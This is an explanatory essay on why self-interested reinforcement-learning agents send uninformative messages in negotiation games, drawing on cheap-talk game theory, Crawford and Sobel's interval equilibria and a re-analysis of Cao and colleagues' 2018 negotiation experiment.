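# Why self-interested learning agents ignore cheap talk in negotiation games

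## Negotiation, free messages and agents that learn from reward

Emergent communication is the study of how artificial agents, usually neural networks, learn to exchange meaningful signals without being given a language. Researchers put the agents in a game, let them send each other symbols, and train them on the game's rewards. The symbols initially mean nothing. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that any meaning has to arise through play. Most of these experiments give all the agents the same reward, but in a negotiation game the players gain from reaching agreement while competing over its terms.

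Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) found in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* that agents trained only on their own share of the goods sent each other uninformative messages, while agents trained on the joint total learned to communicate. The reason for the difference is disputed, with explanations drawing on both game theory and machine learning.

### A division with private values

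Suppose agents A and B have to divide a pepper and a cherry. They take turns making offers, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest offer. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. Each agent has private values, meaning it knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other. A values the pepper at 8 and the cherry at 2. B values the pepper at 2 and the cherry at 8.

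| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes both items | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B takes both items | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pepper to A, cherry to B | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Cherry to A, pepper to B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best split yields 16, while giving everything to one agent yields only 10. But A cannot work out the best split from its own values. If B had valued the pepper at 9 and the cherry at 1, the best split would have given the pepper to B and the cherry to A, for a total of 11, and the original split would have yielded 9. B knows its own values, so one truthful message from B would be enough for A to identify the best split.

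A has reason to doubt that word, given the same table. Each agent gets 8 from the best split and 10 from taking everything, so each would like the other to concede more than the best split requires. Each also prefers 8 to the zero it gets if the negotiation fails. Because their interests partly overlap and partly conflict, it is hard to guess in advance whether talk will help.

### Free messages and binding offers

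Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe cheap talk as messages that are costless, non-binding and unverifiable. Sending such a message does not reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to any action, and the receiver cannot check whether it is true. Farrell had used the same three properties in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), a model of firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Talk helped the firms coordinate, but never completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

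Farrell and Rabin point out that cheap talk affects payoffs through the listener's response. If B signals that it wants the cherry, and A then offers the cherry instead of claiming both items, B gains 8 from a message that has no direct effect on payoffs.

Cao and colleagues gave their agents a proposal channel, which shows the other agent the division that will take effect if it accepts. If A offers the cherry and B accepts, B gets the cherry. Offers also reveal information, since an agent that keeps asking for the pepper probably values it. The message channel, which the 2018 paper calls the linguistic channel, carries strings of symbols with no built-in meaning. When only the message channel is open, each agent still proposes a division on its turn, but the other agent cannot see the proposal and has to accept or refuse it based on symbols that may be unrelated to it.

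### How the agents learn

The agents in these experiments start with no understanding of bargaining and learn by reinforcement learning. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as a loop in which the agent observes its environment, uses its policy to choose an action, and then receives a new observation from the environment. The policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, here a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. The reward is a number that scores the result, and the aim of training is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In the negotiation game, an action specifies whether to accept, what to propose, and which symbols to send.

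Policy-gradient methods change the parameters of the network, written θ, in small steps that raise the expected reward. Cao and colleagues used the simplest of them, called REINFORCE. After a game with reward R, it moves the parameters in proportion to

(R − R̄) · ∇θ log πθ(a | o)

where R̄ is a running average of earlier rewards and πθ(a | o) is the probability that the policy gave to the action a after the observation o. The gradient ∇θ is the direction of change that makes that action more probable. A game that went better than usual therefore makes its actions more likely in future, and a game that went worse makes them less likely.

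The learning rule credits every choice in a game with the single reward at the end, so a useless symbol sent in a lucky game is reinforced along with the offer that earned the points. Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and sends the symbol "circle" with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and "square" otherwise. At θ = 0, the two symbols are equally likely. If the agent sends "circle" and earns 8 points instead of its usual 5, a step size of 0.1 raises θ by 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability of "circle" then rises from 50 to about 54 per cent, even if the other agent never read the symbol. Such accidents cancel out only over many games.

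In the 2018 experiment each agent had its own objective and pursued it separately. An independent learner like this treats the other agent as part of the environment. Lazaridou and Baroni note that it receives the other agent's symbols but has no access to that agent's internal states. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the other agents are usually learning too, so the environment keeps changing. This is also called the moving target problem, and it would not arise if the other agents' policies were fixed. When A updates its policy, B's best response changes, and according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. This makes it harder for a shared code to develop, because a symbol that once got B the cherry may get it nothing after A's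 next update.

Most of these training schemes also include an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and highest for one that picks at random. Agent i then maximises

E[Rᵢ] + λH(πᵢ)

where E[Rᵢ] is its expected reward, H(πᵢ) the entropy of its policy, and λ the weight of the bonus. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) traces the device to work by Williams and Peng in 1991, who added it to promote exploration. For messages it cuts both ways. An agent has to try different symbols before it can find a useful one, but in a working code the symbol depends reliably on what the sender knows, and a large bonus pays the agent for being unreliable.

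Cao and colleagues write A's reward as R = αR_A + βR_B, where R_A and R_B are the two agents' payoffs. A self-interested agent has α = 1 and β = 0, so its reward is its own payoff. A prosocial agent has α = β = 1, so its reward is the sum of both payoffs. If A takes both items in the example, its reward is 10 whether it is self-interested or prosocial. If the agents make the best split, a self-interested A receives 8 and a prosocial A receives 16. Changing only the reward therefore reverses A's ranking of the two outcomes.

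### Babbling and informative equilibria

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. A game with free messages can have several equilibria, and they can differ in whether the messages mean anything.

In this example, both agents are prosocial, and A still values the pepper at 8 and the cherry at 2. B is equally likely to value them at 2 and 8 or at 9 and 1, and only B, the sender, knows which. B sends "circle" or "square", and A, the receiver, reads the message and then decides the division.

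Suppose B sends "circle" when it prefers the cherry and "square" when it prefers the pepper, and A gives B the matching item and keeps the other. The total is 16 in one case and 11 in the other, or 13.5 on average. If B sent the wrong symbol, or A misread the right one, the total would fall. This is an informative equilibrium because the messages carry information and neither agent gains if it alone departs from the code. The code with the two symbols swapped works just as well.

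Now suppose that B picks its symbol at random and A ignores it, which game theorists call babbling. A's best fixed choice is to keep the pepper and give B the cherry, for a total of 16 or 9, an average of 12.5. Again, neither agent can improve the result alone, because B's symbols carry no information and A would ignore them even if they did.

Farrell and Rabin observe that a babbling equilibrium always exists in a cheap-talk game, even when the players want the same thing. They find it an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to lie, because people start from the usual meanings of words. Agents whose symbols begin without meaning have no such starting point, so the objection does not apply to them.

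### Nothing said, or nothing heard

The claim that agents "ignore" a channel can refer to two failures. The sender may send uninformative messages, for instance by repeating one symbol whatever its values are, or the receiver may disregard informative ones.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages vary with what it has observed or is about to do, and positive listening means that a receiver's behaviour changes with the message it gets. A researcher can detect signalling by recording messages and looking for a statistical link with the sender's observations or actions. To detect listening reliably, the researcher has to change the message, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the receiver acts differently. A receiver that only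 ever gets one symbol might well respond to another, but ordinary play would not show this.

Communication needs both a sender that shares useful information and a receiver that acts on it. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cooperative pursuit game in which one agent finds the prey and broadcasts, and a second agent, which cannot see, immediately turns round and heads for the prey.

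Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to send informative messages even when the agents receiving them mostly ignore them. They trained pairs of agents with partly conflicting interests on games in which both sent free messages and then chose actions at the same time, with new payoffs every round. The messages came to predict the senders' own next actions, but changing a message had practically no effect on the other agent in 89.3 per cent of test games with two actions per player and in 99.9 per cent of those with eight.

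The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that sending messages could not help the agents, and retrained them. In the two-action games, the link between what an agent sent and what it did was about as strong as before, at 0.198 on their measure compared with 0.202 with real delivery. This happened because the same inner layers of the network fed both the choice of action and the choice of message. With separate networks, the figure dropped to 0.028. Messages that look meaningful can therefore be a by-product of the architecture, so evidence of signalling alone cannot establish that agents communicate.

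### Three explanations for an empty channel

The agents' incentives may give A no reason to believe B's messages. A self-interested B wants A to concede as much as possible, whatever B's true values are. If one symbol wins larger concessions than the others, B has a motive to send it every time, and A then does well to ignore the messages. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that when agents' interests diverge, senders may pass on only what raises their own reward, which gives receivers less reason to pay attention. On this account, the agents have learned correctly, because the game rewards silence or babbling.

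The learning may have failed instead. In the prosocial example, a babbling pair averages 12.5 and a communicating pair 13.5, but neither agent can gain the extra point by itself. For communication to start, either B has to use its symbols consistently while A still ignores them, or A has to respond to symbols that are still noise. Training may therefore never find a code that would benefit both agents, even when one exists.

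Another possible explanation is that messages added little to the visible offers, which carry information about values and also bind the sender. Lowe and colleagues found something similar in their own games. They trained a separate network to predict an agent's action, and leaving out that agent's message barely reduced the network's accuracy, because the payoffs, which both agents could see, provided nearly as much information.

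More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and some evidence separates them better than others. A proof that a game has no informative equilibrium favours the incentive account, and better training would not then make honest talk last. A proof that one exists leaves the other two accounts open. If agents begin to talk under a better training method with their rewards unchanged, the original silence was at least partly a failure of learning. If they begin to talk once the proposal channel closes, they had been using their offers to communicate. Experiments with people or language models remove the need to invent a code, so their results depend more on incentives. The comparison between self-interested and prosocial agents is harder to interpret, because the prosocial reward removes the motive to mislead and also trains both agents on the same number, which may make a code easier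 to find.

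## What game theory says about believing a free message

If B's interests partly conflict with A's, A needs a reason to believe what B tells it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a receiver that knows how far the sender's interests depart from its own. In their model, a biased sender can still inform the receiver, but only in vague terms, and it must be vaguer when the conflict is larger.

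### A sender that wants slightly more

The sender learns the state ω, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It sends a free message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. The payoffs are

Receiver: −(a − ω)²

Sender: −(a − ω − b)²

The constant b is the sender's bias, and both sides know its value. If the state is 0.40 and the bias is 0.05, the receiver wants the action 0.40 and the sender wants 0.45. Their interests still overlap a lot. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it wants, so the sender's loss from an action of 0.60 would be nine times its loss from an action of 0.40.

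If the receiver believes every reported number, a sender that sees 0.40 reports 0.45 and gets exactly what it wants. A receiver that expects this subtracts 0.05 from each report, so the sender reports 0.50 instead. Farrell and Rabin make the general point that the sender can offset any discount the receiver applies by raising its claim by the same amount.

Farrell and Rabin argue that talk can still be useful here because a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the receiver has only a few possible responses, the sender cannot exaggerate slightly, and a large exaggeration may lead to a response that goes further than the sender wants.

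The receiver's possible responses must be at least 2b apart. Suppose different messages can lead to two actions, a and a′, where a′ is higher. At some state t the sender is indifferent between them, so the action it wants there, t + b, lies exactly halfway between a and a′. At every state above t the sender prefers a′. The sender therefore sends the message that leads to a only at states up to t, and the receiver's best guess on hearing it is at most t. This puts a at least b below the halfway point and a′ at least b above it, so the gap is at least 2b. Extra symbols do not reduce this minimum gap, because it comes from the sender's preferences.

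### Intervals that grow

Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender effectively reports only which of several intervals contains the state. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof.

The lengths of the intervals follow from the sender's position at each cut between two of them. On hearing an interval, the receiver chooses its midpoint, because all the states in it are equally likely. A sender exactly at a cut must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, since otherwise senders just to one side of the cut would switch. Call the cut t, the length of the interval below it ℓ₁, and the length of the interval above it ℓ₂. The two midpoints are t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2, and the action the sender wants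 has to lie halfway between them:

t + b = t + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4

so ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the two intervals were equally long, a sender at the cut would prefer the upper message, because it wants slightly more than the true state. Making the upper interval longer moves its midpoint further away, until claiming it is no longer attractive. High claims are therefore vaguer than low ones.

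Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, a test of language models built on this game, add up the lengths to find how many intervals fit. If there are N of them and the first has length ℓ₁, then

Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The first interval must have a positive length, so the largest possible N is the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is below 1.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, applies the bound to a bias of 0.05. Three intervals give 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, but four give 1.2, which exceeds it. The three intervals have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, with cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47. A sender that sees 0.45 wants the action 0.50. The middle message leads to 0.30, which is 0.20 away, and the top message leads to about 0.73, which is 0.23 away. The sender therefore truthfully sends the middle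 message. It would prefer to claim a slightly higher value, but no message has that meaning.

Equilibria with fewer intervals exist at the same bias. The formulas give these average losses:

| Outcome at b = 0.05 | Cuts | Receiver's actions | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | none | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Two intervals | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Three intervals | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
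| Full truth (not an equilibrium) | – | equal to the state | 0 | 0.0025 |

The sender would do best on average if it always told the truth and the receiver believed it. Its loss would be about a seventh of its loss with three intervals. Free messages cannot achieve this, because once the sender has seen the state it would rather exaggerate, and the receiver knows it. A sender that could commit to a reporting rule in advance would avoid this problem.

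Crawford and Sobel proved that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender sees the state. After seeing it, the sender may prefer a different equilibrium. At a state of 0.45, for example, the sender would rather babble, because an uninformed receiver chooses 0.50, which is the action the sender wants.

Even a slight bias removes much of the detail from the messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues sort the states into 20 equal bins and measure how much the messages reveal about them, on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full truth). The best equilibrium has seven intervals and scores 0.53 at a bias of 0.01, but has two intervals and scores 0.18 at a bias of 0.12.

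Two intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1 for N = 2, and at b = 1/4 it equals exactly 1. With a single cut anywhere above zero, a sender at the cut prefers the upper message, and so do senders slightly below it, so the cut has to move down until the lower interval disappears. When the bias is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

These figures do not carry over directly to the division of a pepper and a cherry. The model has one sender, who reports one number and is always biased upwards, whereas bargainers can disagree about how much each should get but agree about who should have which item. No simple formula covers every game. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies games with any finite number of states and actions, and proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium gives the receiver more than it could get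 by ignoring the sender. This means that no known method answers the question quickly in all large cases.

### A channel that nobody has to use

Babbling is an equilibrium in any cheap-talk game, so it remains one here at every bias, including zero. Opening a free channel can add equilibria to a game, but it removes none of the existing ones. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a training run ending with an unused channel may have converged correctly to one of the game's equilibria, even if a better one was available.

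Crawford and Sobel's bound can show whether a pair of babbling agents had a better equilibrium available, but only if the bias is known and the game has the form the bound assumes.

Garrido-Merchán also makes the stronger claim that the bound is a hard limit for agents in training, whatever their architecture. This goes further than the theorem, which describes only equilibria, outcomes in which neither side wants to change its behaviour, and learners may never settle in one. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) prove that the Crawford-Sobel intervals are not stable when a biased sender learns by trial and error in their version of the game. In their simulations, senders kept changing their messages while revealing more than any equilibrium allows.

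### Claims that are worth making only if true

Farrell and Rabin offer a way to test an individual message without solving the whole game. They call a message self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true but not when it is false.

In their example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while an employer thinks both are equally likely. The employer has to give her a demanding or an undemanding job and wants the job to match her ability. Each cell of the table lists Sally's payoff first and the employer's second.

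| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low, and a demanding job would be too stressful | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low, but she wants the demanding job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Sally has low ability and would find the demanding job too stressful, she gets 1 by admitting her low ability and 0 by claiming high ability. If she has high ability, she gets 2 by telling the truth and 0 by lying. Both claims are self-signalling, so the employer can learn her ability by asking her.

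In the last row the demanding job is better paid and the employer cannot easily monitor performance. A Sally of low ability now gets 2 from claiming high ability and 1 from admitting the truth. Both types would send any message that made the demanding job more likely, so the employer would learn nothing from it. The employer then does best to offer everyone the undemanding job, which earns it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding job. A Sally of high ability gets 0, because a Sally of low ability would copy any free message that could help her.

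A sender may also prefer silence even when the receiver would believe the truth. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is the efficient one. If she tells the employer, it hires her for that task, and she gets 2 while the employer gets 5. If she doesn't, the employer does better to hire her as a manager who chooses the task, and each of them gets 3.

This game does have an equilibrium in which Sally reveals everything, but it requires the employer to read every possible message, including a refusal to answer, as naming one task or the other. Farrell and Rabin consider that implausible for people who share a language, since Sally could say "no comment" and the employer would understand her. They conclude that players will not always reveal as much as the incentives allow. A bargainer that knows something valuable is often in Sally's position, because the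 other side will use the information to pay less.

### Promises, and Aumann's objection

A message about what the sender is about to do also needs to be self-committing, Farrell and Rabin's term for a promise the speaker would want to keep once the listener believed it. Suppose two people want to eat together and three restaurants are equally good. If one of them announces that she is going to the second restaurant and the other believes her, she will want to go there, so the announcement is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because she would have no reason to name that restaurant if she were going somewhere else, and so the two of them meet.

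The next two games, also from Farrell and Rabin, are harder. In a joint enterprise, each partner chooses high or low effort. In a hunt, each hunter chooses to hunt rabbits or a stag, which takes two hunters to catch. The speaker's payoff is listed first.

| What they do | Joint enterprise | Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both give high effort / hunt the stag | 7, 7 | 9, 9 |
| Only the speaker does | 5, 8 | 0, 8 |
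| Only the listener does | 8, 5 | 8, 0 |
| Neither does | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |

A promise of high effort in the joint enterprise is not self-committing. If the listener believes it and works hard, the speaker gets 7 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the listener would do better with low effort even if the promise were sincere, so the promise doesn't change what either player does.

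A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing because, if the listener believes it and hunts the stag, the speaker gets 9 by keeping the promise and only 8 by hunting rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this does not make the promise credible. A speaker who intends to hunt rabbits would make the same promise, since that speaker gets 8 if the listener hunts the stag and only 7 if the listener hunts rabbits too. Hearing the promise should therefore not change the listener's mind. Aumann concluded that cheap talk achieves nothing in this game.

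The objection is strong because the listener needs to be very confident that the speaker will hunt the stag. If she thinks he will with probability p, her expected payoff is 9p from hunting the stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting rabbits. The stag is the better choice only if p exceeds 7/8.

But the objection assumes that the speaker has decided to hunt rabbits before she speaks. If she expects the listener to believe her, she does better by hunting the stag, so she has reason to lie only if she doubts that her promise will work or cannot change her plan. Farrell and Rabin accept that the promise is not self-signalling but still suspect that talk would make the stag hunt much more likely. They compare the promise to a firm's invitation to a rival to restrict output, which the firm would want the rival to accept even if the firm planned to cheat. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors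 from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin cite experimental evidence that broadly supports the law. The payoffs alone do not settle the dispute, which is partly about how people reason.

In a negotiation both sides talk, and their messages may conflict. Farrell and Rabin consider a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Each can credibly announce a destination, but if they announce different ones, neither knows where to go. Arguing over the place can lose them much of the benefit of meeting. Rabin showed in 1994 that this loss is limited. With enough rounds of talk, each player expects, in every plausible equilibrium, at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, since at worst it can give up and let the other choose.

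### Admitting that one is keen to trade

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) argued in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* that free messages can affect the outcome of bargaining over a price. Buyers have a motive to sound indifferent, because they want a low price whatever the item is worth to them, and sellers have a motive to sound reluctant. What they say can still be credible if it influences whether the two sides negotiate at all, as well as the price they reach.

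Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 if she is keen and at 4 if she is not. A keen seller would sell it for anything above 0, and a reluctant one needs at least 6. A quarter of buyers and a quarter of sellers are keen. Neither side knows whether the other is keen, and before bargaining each tells the other whether it is.

If each believes the other, they set a price that splits the gain equally. Two keen parties trade at 5. A keen buyer and a reluctant seller trade at 8, halfway between 10 and 6. A keen seller and a lukewarm buyer trade at 2. If neither claims to be keen, they don't trade, because a lukewarm buyer will pay at most 4 and a reluctant seller needs at least 6.

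| Buyer's value | Buyer's claim | Keen seller (1 in 4) | Reluctant seller (3 in 4) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | keen | pays 5, gains 5 | pays 8, gains 2 | 2.75 |
| 10 | not keen | pays 2, gains 8 | no trade | 2 |
| 4 | keen | no trade | no trade | 0 |
| 4 | not keen | pays 2, gains 2 | no trade | 0.5 |

A keen buyer who feigns indifference to a keen seller gets a lower price and gains 8 instead of 5. But she loses the trade if the seller is reluctant, as most sellers are, so pretending lowers her average gain by 0.75. A lukewarm buyer gains nothing by sounding keen, because the price would then be more than the item is worth to her. The same reasoning applies to sellers, so both sides tell the truth. They trade in every meeting where a profitable deal exists, which is seven in sixteen. Without talk, a single fixed price would produce a trade in at most four in sixteen.

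The equilibrium holds only if no more than two sellers in five are keen. Above that share, the chance of a bargain would outweigh the risk of losing the trade, and keen buyers would pretend to be indifferent. Buyers must also be unable to return after a failed conversation. A buyer who could come back and admit that she was keen would risk little by pretending first.

If a message can affect only the price, the buyer will always send the one that gets her the lowest price. A message can convey information if it also affects what the seller offers. *Strategic Inaccuracy in Bargaining* (Hidir, 2014) studies a buyer who describes her taste before the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A more precise description gets her a better-fitting product, but it also leads the seller to ask for more. She therefore describes her taste only in intervals, and in her best equilibrium, these intervals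 are as wide as they can be without preventing a trade.

Sellers in real markets face a similar choice between price and the chance of a sale. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examines millions of online bargaining interactions and argues that some sellers use round asking prices to show that they will accept less for a quick sale. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than other items, but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. An impatient seller might accept that trade-off, but a patient one would not want to. The data show that incentives can sustain such a signal among people who could already recognise a round number as a hint, but not how agents without a shared convention would develop one.

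The same reasoning applies to dividing items. Suppose A values the pepper and the cherry at 5 each, while B values one of them at 8 and the other at 2, and only B knows which. Both are self-interested, and each would most like to have both items. A makes one offer. If B refuses it, B takes an alternative worth 3 and A gets nothing. If A offers one item at random, B refuses half the time, and A averages 2.5. If B names the item it prefers and A offers it, A gets 5 and B gets 8. B would lose by naming the wrong item, because it would then refuse the offer and get only 3, and A would lose by ignoring the message. Partial conflict alone therefore does not rule out informative talk between self-interested negotiators.

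Without the alternative, B would accept the less valuable item for 2 instead of getting nothing. A would then get 5 whichever item it offered, so it would have no reason to listen.

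## The negotiation experiment and its re-examination

A bargainer has a reason to listen if the other side can turn down an offer it dislikes. Cao and colleagues designed a game in which B can refuse A's offer and propose its own division, so A could gain by finding out what B wants. But their best-known result, that self-interested agents send empty messages, comes from a version in which B cannot see the offer it is accepting, which limits how far the result extends to cheap talk in general.

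### Rules and training

Each game starts with a random pool of 0 to 5 each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent privately receives a random value between 0 and 10 for one unit of each item. Agent A acts on odd turns and agent B on even turns. An agent makes an offer by naming how many of each item it wants. If an agent accepts an offer that claims more items than there are in the pool, both get nothing.

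At first the researchers allowed exactly 10 turns. A could wait until the ninth, claim nearly everything, and leave B to choose between very little and nothing, as in the ultimatum game. To remove this advantage, the researchers drew a random limit for each game, between 4 and 10 turns and about 7 on average, so that neither agent could tell which turn would be the last.

They trained pairs under four conditions: with visible offers only, with messages only, with both, and with neither. An agent's network receives the pool, its own values, and the other agent's latest message and offer, but no record of earlier turns. If a channel is closed, a dummy symbol replaces what the other agent sent through it. The network computes one internal state from these inputs and uses it to choose whether to accept, what message to send and what to offer.

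The researchers trained the self-interested pairs using REINFORCE with an entropy bonus for 500,000 batches of 128 games, or 64 million games. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds, which give each run different random numbers, so that no finding depended on a single lucky run. They tested the agents on separate games, in which each agent always took its most probable action.

### What the pairs scored

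The joint score is the sum of the two payoffs divided by the largest sum that any split of the pool could have produced. A score of 1 means every item went to an agent that valued it at least as much as the other did.

| Agents | Measure | Offers only | Messages only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Joint score | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Self-interested | Turns taken | 3.55 | 5.36 | 3.43 | 3.00 |
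| Prosocial | Joint score | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Prosocial | Turns taken | 3.10 | 3.71 | 2.98 | 2.27 |

Self-interested agents did best when they could see each other's offers. In that case, each agent received more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it, though both made concessions. The first mover's final reward was 0.24 below the value of its opening offer, and the other agent's was 0.18 below its own. Offers moved closer to the best division over the turns, which suggests that the agents were learning about each other's values from the offers.

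With messages only, the self-interested pairs scored 0.75, slightly less than the 0.77 they scored with no channel. Agents could reach either score without exchanging any information. When values range evenly from 0 to 10, an item is worth 5 on average to a given agent and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. If one agent simply takes everything, the pair scores about 5/6.8, or 0.73. If that agent leaves behind the items that are worth nothing to it, the score rises to about 0.80. Both observed scores lie between these two figures.

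The prosocial pairs scored 0.95 without any channel, so messages could add little. Cao and colleagues included this condition because they suspected that a crude strategy, such as one agent taking every item it values at all, might do unexpectedly well. That strategy scores only 0.80, but a slightly better one, in which A keeps the items it values above 5 and leaves the rest to B, scores about 0.93. This is close to the observed score, even though A knows nothing about B's values.

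With messages only, prosocial pairs scored 0.99, and at least three-quarters of their games reached the best possible total. The messages raised the average by only 0.04, but that was most of the possible improvement.

### A high score without agreement on anything

In one game that the 2018 paper reports in full, two self-interested agents could see each other's offers but had no message channel. They negotiated over five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, and their payoffs depended on how much they valued each item. Agent A valued each pepper at 8, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2.

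| Turn | Offer by | Claims for itself (peppers, cherries, strawberries) | A would get | B would get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 4, 2, 0 | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 3 | A | 3, 4, 0 | 52 | 21 | 73 |
| 4 | B | 4, 1, 0 | 37 | 35 | 72 |

The opening offer was impossible because A claimed four strawberries and there was only one. Both agents then lowered their demands, A from a division worth 52 to itself to one worth 37, and B from 38 to 35.

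The best division gives A all the cherries and B the strawberry, for a total of 77. The peppers can go to either agent, since both value them equally. B's last offer yields 72, or 0.94 of the maximum. It falls short because B keeps one cherry, which A values more than B does, and leaves A the strawberry, which B values more than A does.

If A had taken the entire pool, it would have received 76 points and B none. The joint score would have been 0.99, higher than for the division the agents negotiated. The five peppers add 40 points to the total whoever gets them, so the agents could split half of the value in this game in any way without affecting the joint score. A high joint score therefore does not show that the agents talked or that either conceded anything.

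The score can also be low when one agent takes everything. If B took the whole pool, it would get 57, which is 0.74 of the maximum. Averaging over many games evens out the winner's luck in the values it was given, but the score still combines whether items went to the agent that valued them more with whether the agents reached a deal at all. It doesn't measure how the agents shared the gain.

### What the messages contained

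Self-interested agents mostly sent the same symbol over and over in the tests, but they may not have settled on it during training. Agents took their most probable action in the tests, so one that had chosen almost randomly among several symbols during training would have repeated whichever was slightly more likely. A fixed symbol and random babbling are equally uninformative, but they would suggest that the agents had learned differently.

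The prosocial pairs' messages seem to have been informative, since those pairs probably could not have reached 0.99 with hidden offers unless one agent had used what the other sent.

Only one agent in a prosocial pair needs to reveal its values. If B does, A can combine B's values with its own and propose the best division.

### Why a hidden offer defeats its description

When the proposal channel is closed, the hidden offer still takes effect if the other agent accepts. A self-interested agent can therefore describe one division and propose another.

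In the game above, suppose A sends a message that B understands as the division worth 37 to A and 35 to B. B cannot see A's actual offer, so B accepts with the same probability q whether or not the offer matches the message. A expects 37q if it matches and 76q if A secretly claims everything, so A does better by claiming everything whenever B might accept.

The argument applies to any message m. Let x be the items A claims, v its values for them, q(m) the probability that B accepts after m, and C(m) what A expects if B refuses. A's expected payoff is

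q(m) · (v · x) + (1 − q(m)) · C(m)

where v · x is the total value to A of the items it claims. B does not observe x, so neither q(m) nor C(m) depends on it. A therefore maximises its payoff by claiming every item it values above zero, whatever it says. B should expect to receive only items that are worthless to A, and no description of the offer can credibly promise more.

Telling A what B wants is no more useful. In the visible game, B might refuse an offer without cherries, so A has a reason to find out whether B likes them. If the offer is hidden, B cannot refuse it for that reason, and A still does best by claiming everything. B's private values could change A's offer only if A cared about B's payoff or had no use for the items.

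The agents might still use messages to settle whose offer goes through. Each does better if the other accepts, but both lose if neither does, so a signal for one of them to give way could be worth following. The signal would determine which agent took the pool, but it would not help allocate each item to the agent that values it more.

The published results fit this analysis fairly well. Cao and colleagues report that self-interested agents with only a message channel randomly alternated between taking everything and getting nothing. Their games lasted 5.36 turns on average, while games between agents without any channel lasted 3.00 turns, with very little variation. The longer games could reflect an unsettled contest over who would give way, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

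A shared code could therefore achieve little for self-interested agents with hidden offers. Better training would not make A keep a promise that B could not check. But this conclusion depends on both hidden offers and partial conflict, and many negotiations have conflict without hidden offers.

### Comparisons that isolate talk

To measure the effect of messages, a researcher has to compare conditions that differ only in whether the message channel is open. The four conditions allow two such comparisons for each kind of agent.

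| Agents | Offers hidden: score without, then with messages | Offers visible: score without, then with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.92 |

Adding messages raised the joint score in only one of the four comparisons. The gap between 0.75 with messages only and 0.87 with offers only is larger, but it does not isolate the value of talk, because the two conditions differ both in what the agents can say and in whether an agent sees the deal it is accepting.

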